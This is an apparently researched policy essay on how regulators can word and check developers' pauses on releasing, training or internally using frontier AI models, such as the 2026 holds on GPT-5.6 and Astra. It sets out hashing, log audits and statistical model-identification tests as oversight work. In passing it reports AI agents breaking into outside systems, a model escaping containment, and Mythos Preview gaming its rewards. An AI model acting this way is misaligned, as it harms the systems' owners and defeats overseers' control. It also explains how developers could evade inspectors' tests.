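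Ancestry does not cover *distillation*, in which a developer has one model write a large number of answers and trains another to imitate them. The second model can acquire much of the first one's ability, but its weights may have started from somewhere else, so comparing the two files may show no connection. The evidence is in the training data and in the logs of whoever had the first model write the answers. To cover distillation, a drafter could add only models for which the developer deliberately generated training data with the restricted model. Adding "any model trained on its outputs" would go too far, because if staff use the restricted model to write code, that code will soon be in the company's ordinary files and may then enter the training data of everything the company builds. The narrower clause leaves some room for argument about intent, but a developer would find it hard to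 explain a job that produces millions of answers as ordinary staff use.

A commitment covering any model as capable as the restricted one would also catch a replacement trained from scratch, but Anthropic's experience suggests that such a commitment is difficult to define. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, included a threshold for models that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the former. It revised the threshold again in July, and it acknowledges in the policy's changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A regulator enforcing a three-week hold would not have time to resolve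 this kind of ambiguity.

The policy is also an example of a developer deciding for itself which models count. Anthropic promises regular risk reports on all its public models, and on internal ones when it determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. Because the test is Anthropic's own determination, an outsider could hardly prove that it had wrongly left a model out. The commitment is firmer for internal models that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, because the reports must always cover them and an inspector could look for them.

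### Who may use it

People can disagree about what counts as a "release", so a drafter can instead state who may send requests to the model and who may hold a copy of its weights. OpenAI gave partners access to GPT-5.6 during its hold, which was a release for those partners. A partner might build the model into a product with millions of users, so the text has to bar partners from passing access on. If the developer rents computers from a cloud company, that company may be storing the weights, so the text should name it as a holder too.

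Staff, including contractors, need a separate list. Agents are harder to list because an agent can work through the account of the employee who started it. If a log shows 4,000 requests to the model from one engineer's account at 3 a.m., an inspector can't tell whether the engineer had permission to run an agent or whether that agent started others by itself. The commitment should therefore require each agent to have its own account and a named employee responsible for it.

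### Dates and exceptions

The commitment must state the date and hour it takes effect and what happens to people who already have access. When South Korea suspended downloads of DeepSeek's app, existing users could keep using it. Allowing this may be sensible, but the regulator should make that choice deliberately.

A commitment to hold back a product should end with an event that both sides can date, such as a letter from the regulator. "When the review is complete" is not precise enough, because an agency may finish its tests, brief ministers and publish its findings weeks apart. A developer will also want a final date, since a slow agency could otherwise keep its product off the market indefinitely. If the review may run past that date, the regulator should have the right to extend the hold, up to a few days before it ends.

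Exceptions can undo the rest of a commitment. Alongside the delay, Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), models the company has confirmed as safe for internal use remain available for security and safety research during the wait. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety research and which as capability research, and that Amodei doesn't promise anyone will log which jobs used the model. The two are hard to separate even in good faith. Teaching a model to notice its own mistakes, for example, makes it both safer and better at research.

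An exception is easier to check if it lists the permitted projects and people and sets a budget in *chip-hours* (one chip-hour is one AI processor running for one hour). The developer should also have to record each use before it starts. An inspector could then compare the job records with the list without judging anyone's motives.

### Reports, records and checkers

Under its scaling policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of *determining* that an internal model falls within the scope of its risk reports. The company cannot miss this deadline until it makes that determination, and a short hold could end before the 30 days do. A commitment for a short review should instead set a deadline in hours, counted from the first automated alert or employee report. It should also require a *compliance statement*, a signed declaration at fixed intervals that the developer has kept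 the promise. A missing statement then gives the regulator a reason to ask questions, even if nobody has reported a problem.

The commitment should list the records the developer must keep. For a release hold, these are mainly logs of requests to the model, logs of copies made of its weights, and records of training jobs. If the commitment makes any gap in these records a breach, the regulator doesn't have to prove what happened during the gap. A developer may fairly ask for a lighter penalty if the gap was caused by an ordinary server failure, but the gap is still a breach.

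The commitment must also name who may check it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access who would verify that a company keeps its commitments. Anthropic has since admitted METR, which measures what AI models can do, along with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but thinks developers have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Tech Trenches writes that when METR reported on its weeks inside Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Redacting a public report may be reasonable, but for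 an interim commitment, evaluators need the right to give the regulator an unredacted version without asking the developer.

### Rewriting a vague pledge

Suppose a developer under review promises: "We will not broadly release the model until the review is complete." It could keep that promise, on some reading, and still do any of the following:

- give access to 5,000 selected customers, or to one partner whose app has millions of users
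- sell a fine-tuned or distilled version under another name
- let its agents use the model to rewrite the company's software
- hand a copy of the weights to a foreign subsidiary or a cloud company
- launch on the day that officials finish testing, before they have decided anything
- delete the access logs every week, and decline to show them to anyone

The version below closes these gaps. The names, dates and numbers are only illustrations.

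| Subject | New wording | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "The model" means the weights file that we declared to the regulator on March 1, every checkpoint from the same training run, any model that we make by altering or further training one of these, and any model for which we use them to generate training data. | Training records that lead from a product in service back to one of these files, or to data they wrote |
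| Outside users | Only employees of the twelve organisations in Annex 1 may send requests to the model. They may not offer it to anyone else. | A request from any other outside account; a partner's product that returns the model's answers |
| Weights | We will store the weights only on the systems in Annex 2. | A record of a transfer to another system, or a copy on one |
| Internal use | Only the 40 employees in Annex 3 may use the model. Every agent has its own account and a responsible employee. | A request from an unlisted employee or agent |
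| Who must comply | This promise covers us and our subsidiaries. We will require the same of companies that host the model for us. | A hosting company's usage or billing records that show traffic missing from our logs |
| Period | The hold starts at 18:00 UTC on March 1. It ends when the regulator notifies us in writing that the review is over, or on April 30 unless the regulator extends it by April 27. | Any prohibited event with a time stamp inside the period |
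| Exceptions | Other employees may test the model's safety if we first log their names, the purpose and the computing budget, up to 5,000 chip-hours in total. | A test with no earlier entry, or a total above the limit |
| Reports | We will report any breach within 24 hours of the first alert or employee report. A named executive will sign a compliance statement every Monday. | An alert more than 24 hours older than the report; a missing statement |
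| Records | We will keep all request logs, transfer logs and job records until one year after the hold ends. | A gap in the logs, whatever the cause |
| Checks | Two named officials and one named evaluator may read these records within four hours of asking, and may tell the regulator anything they find. | A late or refused answer |
| Changes | We will not change or withdraw this promise without ten days' written notice. | New conduct with no notice at least ten days earlier |

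Under the original wording, an inspector who found 5,000 outside users would have to argue about what "broadly" means, whereas one unlisted account is enough to show a breach of the new wording. Most of the other clauses also specify which record to check and what in it would show a breach.

The new text still has weaknesses. Nearly all the evidence comes from the developer's own systems, and only the hosting companies' records are independent. If thieves copy the weights, the developer has not broken its promise about storage, although it must still report the theft. The text is also long, so a regulator that expects short holds should keep a draft ready, with blanks for the names and dates.

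### Promises that their author can rewrite

The clause on changes is needed because a company can usually revise its own policy, however well the other clauses are worded. Anthropic's scaling policy is the best-documented example. The first version, from September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic explained that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready, as quoted by PC Gamer. By March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

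This promise was conditional, though many readers took it as unconditional. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote had always let the company loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. At first this applied only in an extreme emergency, but the policy's second version extended it to cases in which a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

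In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause promise, mainly because of competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also said its tests were inconclusive. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Some of the strictest security measures were also more than any single company could carry out.

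The critics worried most about what Anthropic might now do. Williams and Freund argued that breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas releasing a model after publishing a report that admits a high risk would not provoke the same reaction. They feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and noted that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". But he credited the company for saying so openly, and Williams and Freund also came to think that admitting the limits was better than leaving in place a promise it wouldn't follow.

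Anthropic's competition argument is serious, and a regulator can partly answer it by imposing the same hold on every developer in the same position. But the episode shows that a regulator can't rely much on a text the developer controls. Under its own rules, Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, and the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. It issued five versions of the text between February 24 and July 8, 2026. In May 2025, the month it activated stricter safeguards for some models, it amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It gave reasons, including that few employees could carry out such a theft, but an inspector who had started work under the old footnote would have found a different standard by the end of the month.

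Anthropic's remaining pause promise depends on its own beliefs. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed to contain the risks, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". An inspector can't verify whether the company holds that belief. Anthropic did delay training in November 2026, nine months after it dropped the original promise, so the absence of that promise didn't predict its conduct.

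An interim commitment should copy the relevant wording into a separate document, not refer to a company policy "as amended". The regulator should have to agree to any change. If the promise is voluntary and the developer won't accept that requirement, the next best option is a notice period before any change. Ten days may be enough for a regulator to prepare an interim measure, if it has the power to order one.

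### Precise terms and broad terms

Precise terms have their own drawbacks. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the scaling policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It argued that the extra days had produced better tests, and then lengthened the interval to six months. If the policy had required testing "regularly", nobody could have identified a breach. But this breach was trivial, and a regulator that pursues many like it will waste its time and annoy a developer that is otherwise cooperating.

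A developer can also obey a precise clause in a way that defeats its purpose. It could fill a list of twelve partners with the twelve largest companies it can find, or use the chip-hours allowed for safety tests on its most valuable research. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. I expect he is right about reports, whose value depends on their quality, but less so about release holds, where an inspector mostly checks whether a release happened.

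Anthropic has moved towards broader terms. In 2024 it removed specific requirements, such as the share of computing power it would spend on drawing out a model's abilities during tests, because new research might make such methods outdated. In 2026 it called lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid". This is a good argument for broad terms in a policy that has to last for years in a fast-moving field, but a weak one for a three-week hold, in which very little can become outdated. Broad terms also work worst over short periods, because the two sides could still be arguing about what "broadly" means when the hold ends.

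When a standstill lasts for months, the developer has time to find ways around each clause, so the regulator will also want a general clause, for example that the developer will not use the model in any way to advance its next model. To make that clause enforceable, the regulator can require the developer to ask first when it is unsure whether a project is allowed. The developer must describe the project in writing, and the regulator must answer within, say, two working days. If the developer goes ahead without asking, the regulator still has to show that the project was doubtful enough to need a question, but that is easier than proving that it broke the general clause.

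## Checking a hold on release

The hold on GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case of a developer keeping a new model from the public while officials examined it, but outsiders could check almost nothing.

### The hold on GPT-5.6

On June 24, 2026, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked the company to give its next model to a small group of partners first, The Information reported. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The source also said that Altman had discussed it the same day with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*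 cites sources who describe a sterner conversation, in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model publicly without prior approval.

Two days later OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over that list. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report OpenAI's description that it shared names and the government gave feedback. If officials approved each customer, a checker could use their list to identify breaches, because any customer not on it would be one. If officials only received names, OpenAI could add a company and tell them days later without breaching its commitment.

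OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company said in its announcement that this kind of process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks, and should not become the long-term default. TechCentral reported that Altman wrote on X that he had nothing against extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Politicians objected too, including Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who complained that appointees were deciding who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026).

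During the hold, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 7 that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI announced that night that it would launch on July 9. A White House official then disputed that there had been any approval, citing the executive order on voluntary testing and saying that "no such permission is required or granted". So the two sides did not publicly agree that there was a restriction to lift.

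The hold also ended gradually. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* that OpenAI was already widening the preview around the world before the launch, which itself took about 24 hours to reach everyone. An inspector would have struggled to identify the hour when access by an unlisted user stopped being a breach.

### What outsiders could confirm

In late June, anyone with a ChatGPT account could see that GPT-5.6 was not in the model menu. Beyond that, the public had to rely on what testers chose to mention, because OpenAI had not named its partners. On July 8, Pietro Schirano, who runs the design company MagicPath AI, wrote that he had been testing the model "for months", and Theo Browne of the chatbot platform T3 Chat wrote about the time "when we lost access to 5.6". Both posts appear in Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026).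 Mynavi News reported that Dan Shipper, head of the media company Every, wrote that his staff had been testing it for about a month.

Schirano and Shipper must have started using the model before June 26, so some companies had it before there was an approved list. Browne's remark is consistent with losing access when the hold began. Outsiders can't tell whether Schirano and Shipper were on the list, stopped and later resumed, or carried on throughout. None of this is evidence of a breach, because no public text set out what early testers had to do.

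One outside evaluator, METR (2026), did have official access. It used an API to test the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its post before publication. METR says that OpenAI changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. API access lets an evaluator measure what a model does, but doesn't show who else has access to it.

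The hold apparently did not restrict internal use. In its launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI reports that its researchers' average daily output from the model during internal testing was more than twice the highest level they had reached with GPT-5.5.

On August 3, five US senators wrote to six senior officials about these restrictions and the ones on Anthropic (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). One of the restrictions had ended a month earlier, and the senators were still asking for basic facts about it. They asked which standards and legal powers the administration relies on, which officials decide, and how those officials record the changes they ask a developer to make to a model.

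### Fixing the model's identity

A regulator that wants to do better next time should first record exactly which model the hold covers. The product name is not enough, because a developer can update a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026.

The usual tool for identifying a file is a *cryptographic hash*, a short number that a program computes from the file's contents. The most common method, SHA-256, works like this:

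1. The program cuts the file into blocks of 64 bytes and pads out the last one, adding the file's length.
2. It starts with a fixed 256-bit number, which is the same for every file.
3. It scrambles the first block together with this number in 64 rounds of simple arithmetic, which produces a new 256-bit number.
4. It repeats this with the next block and the newest number until it reaches the end of the file. The last number is the hash, which people usually write as 64 digits and letters.

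Each step feeds into the next, so a change anywhere in the file alters everything that follows. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly produced two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A regulator can also record a second hash using a different method, such as SHA-3, in case someone finds a weakness in SHA-256. The developer can hand over the hash without revealing the weights.

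A large model's weights usually fill many files. The inspector hashes each one, puts the results in a list and hashes the list, which gives a single number for the whole model. At 500 megabytes per second, hashing a terabyte of weights takes a little over half an hour. The inspector should run the program, since the developer's own software could be written to print any number. On a later visit, the inspector picks a server that is answering partners' requests, hashes the model files loaded on it in the same way and compares the result with the original number.

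A matching hash is extremely strong evidence that two files are identical, but a different hash is little evidence that the models are different. Any change to the file produces an unrelated hash, including fine-tuning, compression, changing the last digit of a single weight, or saving the same weights in another format. A developer could therefore make the held model fail to match the recorded hash within minutes and then serve it.

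To find out whether one model descends from another, the inspector needs the training records or a statistical test such as the one in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). The test works because fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's behaviour intact. The tester sends many varied prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and unrelated control models. If the suspect's answers match the parent's significantly more often than the controls' answers do, the suspect probably descends from the parent. The test has no fixed threshold, such as 20% agreement, because heavy fine-tuning lowers the agreement and light fine-tuning barely affects it. An inspector would therefore get a probability, and the test might miss a heavily fine-tuned model.

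The hash also can't show whether the developer declared the right file. On the first day, the inspector should send the same prompts to the model in the declared file and to the service that partners are using, and check that the answers appear to come from the same model.

### Comparing the list with the logs

The second step is to compare the list of permitted recipients with the developer's own records. The list should identify accounts, because one company may have dozens, and give the date and hour of each change. OpenAI expected to add companies to its preview a week after it began, so a comparison with the first version of that list would have wrongly flagged any companies added later.

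Three kinds of record are useful. Permission settings show which accounts can select the model, billing records show who is paying for it, and access logs show each request. A computer can compare every entry, so there is no reason to take a sample. The discrepancies mean different things:

| What the inspector finds | What it may mean | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted account has permission but has sent no requests | Preparation for a launch, or a forgotten test account | Who granted the permission, and when |
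| An unlisted account has sent requests | A breach, unless the account belongs to staff or an evaluator whom the hold allows | The account's owner and its full history |
| There are requests but no bill | A free trial, an internal account or a private deal | The contract, or the name of the employee responsible |
| There is a bill but no requests | Missing logs | The server records for the same hours |
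| A listed account sends requests day and night for thousands of different end users | A partner has put the model into a product | The partner's agreement with the developer |

The first row is the most valuable because it can reveal a breach before it happens. The last is the hardest to judge. For example, OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Lovable, which helps people build apps, describing GPT-5.6 as one of the models it now uses. A list naming such a company would not show whether it was testing a model internally for two weeks or offering it to all its customers.

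All these records belong to the developer, which could leave something out, so the inspector can ask a few partners for their own request counts and compare the totals. Cloud companies' records can help too. Mint, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that Amazon Bedrock, which gives Amazon's customers access to models from several developers, was expected to be one of the main routes to GPT-5.6. In that case, Amazon would have its own bills and logs, and an inspector who read only OpenAI's might miss part of the traffic.

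Verifiers can easily test the logs by having a partner send requests that contain an unusual phrase and record the times, then checking whether those requests appear in the logs. This catches careless record-keeping, but not a developer that accurately logs its listed partners' requests and logs nothing for a secret customer.

### Testing public services for the held model

In the third step, the inspector opens ordinary accounts and tries to work out which model is answering. The developer could have released the held model under another name, or could be quietly sending it a small share of users' requests to test it. This step needs no cooperation from the developer.

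Researchers have built statistical tests for almost this problem, because customers worry that a provider will charge for a good model and serve a cheaper one. In 2024, one team found that 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models gave answers that did not statistically match the original weights. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes that result and proposes a much cheaper method, which works because AI models are bad at choosing randomly. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, each model favours certain numbers, and the pattern of its answers can be used to identify it.

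Bruckner put ten such questions to 165 models in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, using about 326,000 requests at a cost of $34.44. To check a service, the tester compares its pattern of answers with that of a trusted copy of the model and accepts the claim if the two are close enough. A stricter threshold lets fewer impostors through but produces more false alarms. When the threshold was set to make the two error rates equal, both were 7.3% with all 40 question-language combinations and 10.6% with eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers.

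For a hold, the trusted copy would be the held model itself, which the regulator would need permission to query. The method also requires models that can answer without reasoning first, so Bruckner had to exclude those that always use a hidden chain of reasoning, which include some of the strongest.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, covers the harder case of a provider that sends only some requests to a different model. The tester runs the advertised model on a separate computer and measures how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest providers choose different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, which make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the method first corrects for this shift. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations above the expected level and flags the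 service if there are more of them than honest settings would produce.

In tests on 26 honest services, the method raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests and less than 16 cents in fees. Two earlier tests detected nothing in the same comparison when the researchers adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings. One of them, described in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), checks where the service's answer ranks among answers from a reference copy.

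*API-TAIL* failed in one setting that closely resembles a release hold. The second model was the previous version of the advertised one, running on the original developer's platform with ordinary user settings. At a 10% share, the method never detected it, even with 400 requests, and at 25% it did so only 7% of the time. A held model is usually the successor to one the same developer already sells, so the two may be just as hard to tell apart. But the method detected the same older version 69% of the time when another company served it, so one result is weak evidence of how it will perform on another service.

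The tester also needs the advertised model's weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish theirs. A regulator could run the calculation on the developer's premises. It may also be able to require the developer to provide *log-probabilities*, the scores a model gives to each possible next word, which customers usually can't get. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that tests based on the text alone withstand some kinds of evasion but fail against others, while log-probabilities offer stronger guarantees.

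Some products hide the model behind an agent that plans, uses tools and returns only a finished result. *CAPTA* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions to infer which model is behind the agent. The tester puts each question to every candidate model many times, records how often each model picks each option, and finds the candidate whose pattern best matches the agent's choices. Because the method picks the best match among the candidates, it will misidentify a held model that is not one of them.

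A developer can defeat any of these tests if it recognises the tester's requests and sends them to the permitted model. The 2025 rank-based test therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, and Bruckner's questions are easy to rephrase. The inspector also needs accounts that the developer can't connect to the regulator.

An advertisement for a held model is weak evidence that the developer has released it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines whether "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, supply the models they claim to. During a hold, such a service might advertise the held model but serve an older one, so the inspector should test the service before accusing anyone.

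With a false-alarm rate of 7%, a sweep of 100 honest services would flag about seven. Repeating the test may not remove these errors, because an unusual but legitimate setup can cause the same one every time. In Bruckner's data, 10 of 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model gave answers as different as those of two unrelated models. Some of these providers may have been serving a different model, but an inspector couldn't tell from the answers alone. A flag is a good reason to ask for a service's logs, but it is not enough to justify a fine.

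### Retesting Grok

Outsiders can also test a promise to restrict what a model does. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised pictures of real people, X announced limits on the images Grok would make. Regulators in several countries, including Britain's Ofcom, were investigating. Nine Reuters reporters then gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other and asked it to make them sexualised or humiliating, often adding that the person pictured had not consented.

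Reuters reported in February that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in a first round in mid-January, and with 29 of 43 in a second round near the end of the month. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such pictures, while the chatbot still made them. A tester who looked only at the public account would have concluded that the limits were working. xAI, the company behind Grok, did not answer Reuters' detailed questions and sent its standard press reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

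The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The reporters' results are much stronger evidence that the problem continued than that it was shrinking. It is less clear whether each image broke X's promise, because X had limited some of its restrictions to places where such images are illegal.

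### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the tests had found nothing. If a breach shows up in a share *p* of all possible checks, one random check is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining *p* solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives approximately *p* = 3/*n* because ln 0.05 is about −3.

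If *n* random checks find no breach, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the true breach rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean checks, that upper bound is about 1%. If Grok had refused all 55 prompts in the first round, the reporters could have said only that it complied with fewer than about 5.5% of such requests.

The bound assumes that a check always detects a breach. If checks detect only a share *d* of breaches, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). With a detection rate of 70%, a breach rate of up to 1.4% is still possible after 300 clean checks. The checks must also be random, both in time and in the choice of accounts and questions. If a developer opened a held model to everyone for two hours during a thirteen-day hold, 300 checks at random moments would have about an 85% chance of catching it. If those two hours fell at night, 300 checks made during office hours would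 miss it.

A breach can be serious even if few users have improper access. If one user in 10,000 has it, an inspector would need about 30,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding such a user. It therefore makes sense to compare every account in the logs and to sample only where the inspector can't see them.

### Copies outside the developer's control

None of these checks finds a stolen copy of the weights, or one that an employee has privately given to a friend. Such a copy runs on other machines and sends no requests to the developer's servers, and checks of public services miss a model that is run privately. If someone posts the weights on a public site, a search for the recorded hash will find an exact copy, but not one that has been rounded or reformatted.

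The inspector's best chance of detecting a copy is to check the logs of the systems that store the weights. Copying a terabyte over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours and should stand out. But someone could spread the copying over a thirteen-day hold at about seven megabits per second, roughly the rate of a high-definition video stream. The logs also have to go back to the day the developer finished the model, because someone may have taken a copy before the hold began.

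## Checking a standstill on training or internal use

A developer can break a standstill on its own computers without involving anyone outside, whereas breaking a release hold means giving outsiders access to the model, and they may report it. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026, and almost everything the public knows about what stopped and when comes from the companies' own statements.

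### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters (large groups of linked chips) straight after the break-in for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let jobs resume one by one as it secured them. It also paused *reinforcement learning* (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In RL, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

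*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued during the pause. After the two weeks, OpenAI still held back its largest planned RL run and many jobs involving Astra, an unreleased model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities. Astra's case was the closest to an interim commitment. OpenAI's own safety framework required it to slow the model's development, and a White House official told reporters that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This notice told officials what OpenAI intended but gave them no way to check that it followed through.

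OpenAI's post doesn't say when the RL pause began and ended or how many chips it freed, and it mentions no outside check. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company said it had built the model on its largest training run ever, with more than 100,000 chips. This may fit everything OpenAI had announced, since that run could have ended before July. But an outsider can't tell whether the paused RL run was separate from Astra's or had quietly resumed.

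Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes the company's pauses after Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic says it stopped outside organisations' hacking tests of its pre-release models, briefly stopped its own, and paused "higher-risk RL environments" (sets of practice tasks with programs that score them) on those models for several weeks. By the end of August, both kinds of test and most RL had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for human review or a better version of the classifier that blocks escape attempts.

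Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had "paused training of unreleased models", which is broader than what Anthropic said. Anthropic could have kept training all of those models throughout the pause in lower-risk environments. An inspector relying on the news story would look for models whose weights had stopped changing, and would report a breach where there was none. METR later got wide access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff under an eight-week agreement, but Anthropic had asked it to investigate the incidents, not the pause.

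Anthropic's post also mentions an earlier standstill that would have been much easier to check. In April the company froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. Software teams normally keep a dated history of every change, so an inspector would only have to look for entries from that month.

In September OpenAI paused again, after a research model in training got limited access to the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's report that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. An automatic shutdown had failed, and the affected run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).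 An inspector should therefore record when jobs actually ended, which can be hours after the order to stop them.

Even the length of this pause is uncertain. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed RL and internal use on October 1, eleven days after the pause began, which puts the start on September 20, the day of the incident. But the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) places the decision to halt on September 25, which would make the pause six days long. OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", so it judged for itself when the pause should end.

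OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks before that, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have had no reason to think the standstill was over. A regulator can prevent this with a clause requiring notice before any paused work resumes.

### The records a standstill leaves

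Large computing clusters run a *job scheduler*, a program that decides which chips work on which task. An inspector can start with the scheduler's records, because they usually show who started each job, when, and on how many chips. The inspector can then compare them with five other kinds of record.

| Record | Who controls it | What it can show | How it can be incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler records | The developer, or the cloud company running the cluster | Which job used which chips, and who started it | Vague job names; one long reservation that covers many tasks; machines outside the scheduler |
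| Chip counters | Whoever operates the servers | How busy each chip was | They don't show what the chip was working on; operators may keep them only briefly |
| Electricity meters | The power company or the data centre's owner | Whether the site was working hard | Other tenants; the load stays the same if chips switch to permitted work |
| Cloud bills | The cloud company | How many chips the developer rented, and for how long | Rentals through a subsidiary or another cloud company |
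| Checkpoints | The developer | That somebody trained a model during the standstill | Deleted files; edited dates; copies on undeclared storage |
| Internal access logs | The developer | Which staff and agents used a model | Shared accounts; a copy of the weights running outside the logged service |

Electricity data and cloud bills would be the hardest records for the developer to falsify, because other companies control them, but they show the least about what the chips were doing. OpenAI's August pause would probably not have shown up on a power meter, because a company with a backlog of experiments has little reason to leave chips idle. The records that show the purpose of the work are mostly the developer's own.

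Checkpoints are the most direct evidence of a breach. If a standstill on training a model began on the first of the month, a checkpoint of that model created on the fifth is close to proof that the developer broke it. A long training run can hardly do without checkpoints, because hardware fails often and the developer would otherwise lose all its work. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. A fine-tuning job that takes a few hours can do without checkpoints.

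Missing checkpoints are harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model, which had learned to game its rewards, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. An inspector who saw only the surviving files would find that the chips had run for three days but that no weights remained from that period. A developer that deleted the evidence of a forbidden run would leave the same gap, so developers should have to log each deletion and the reason for it.

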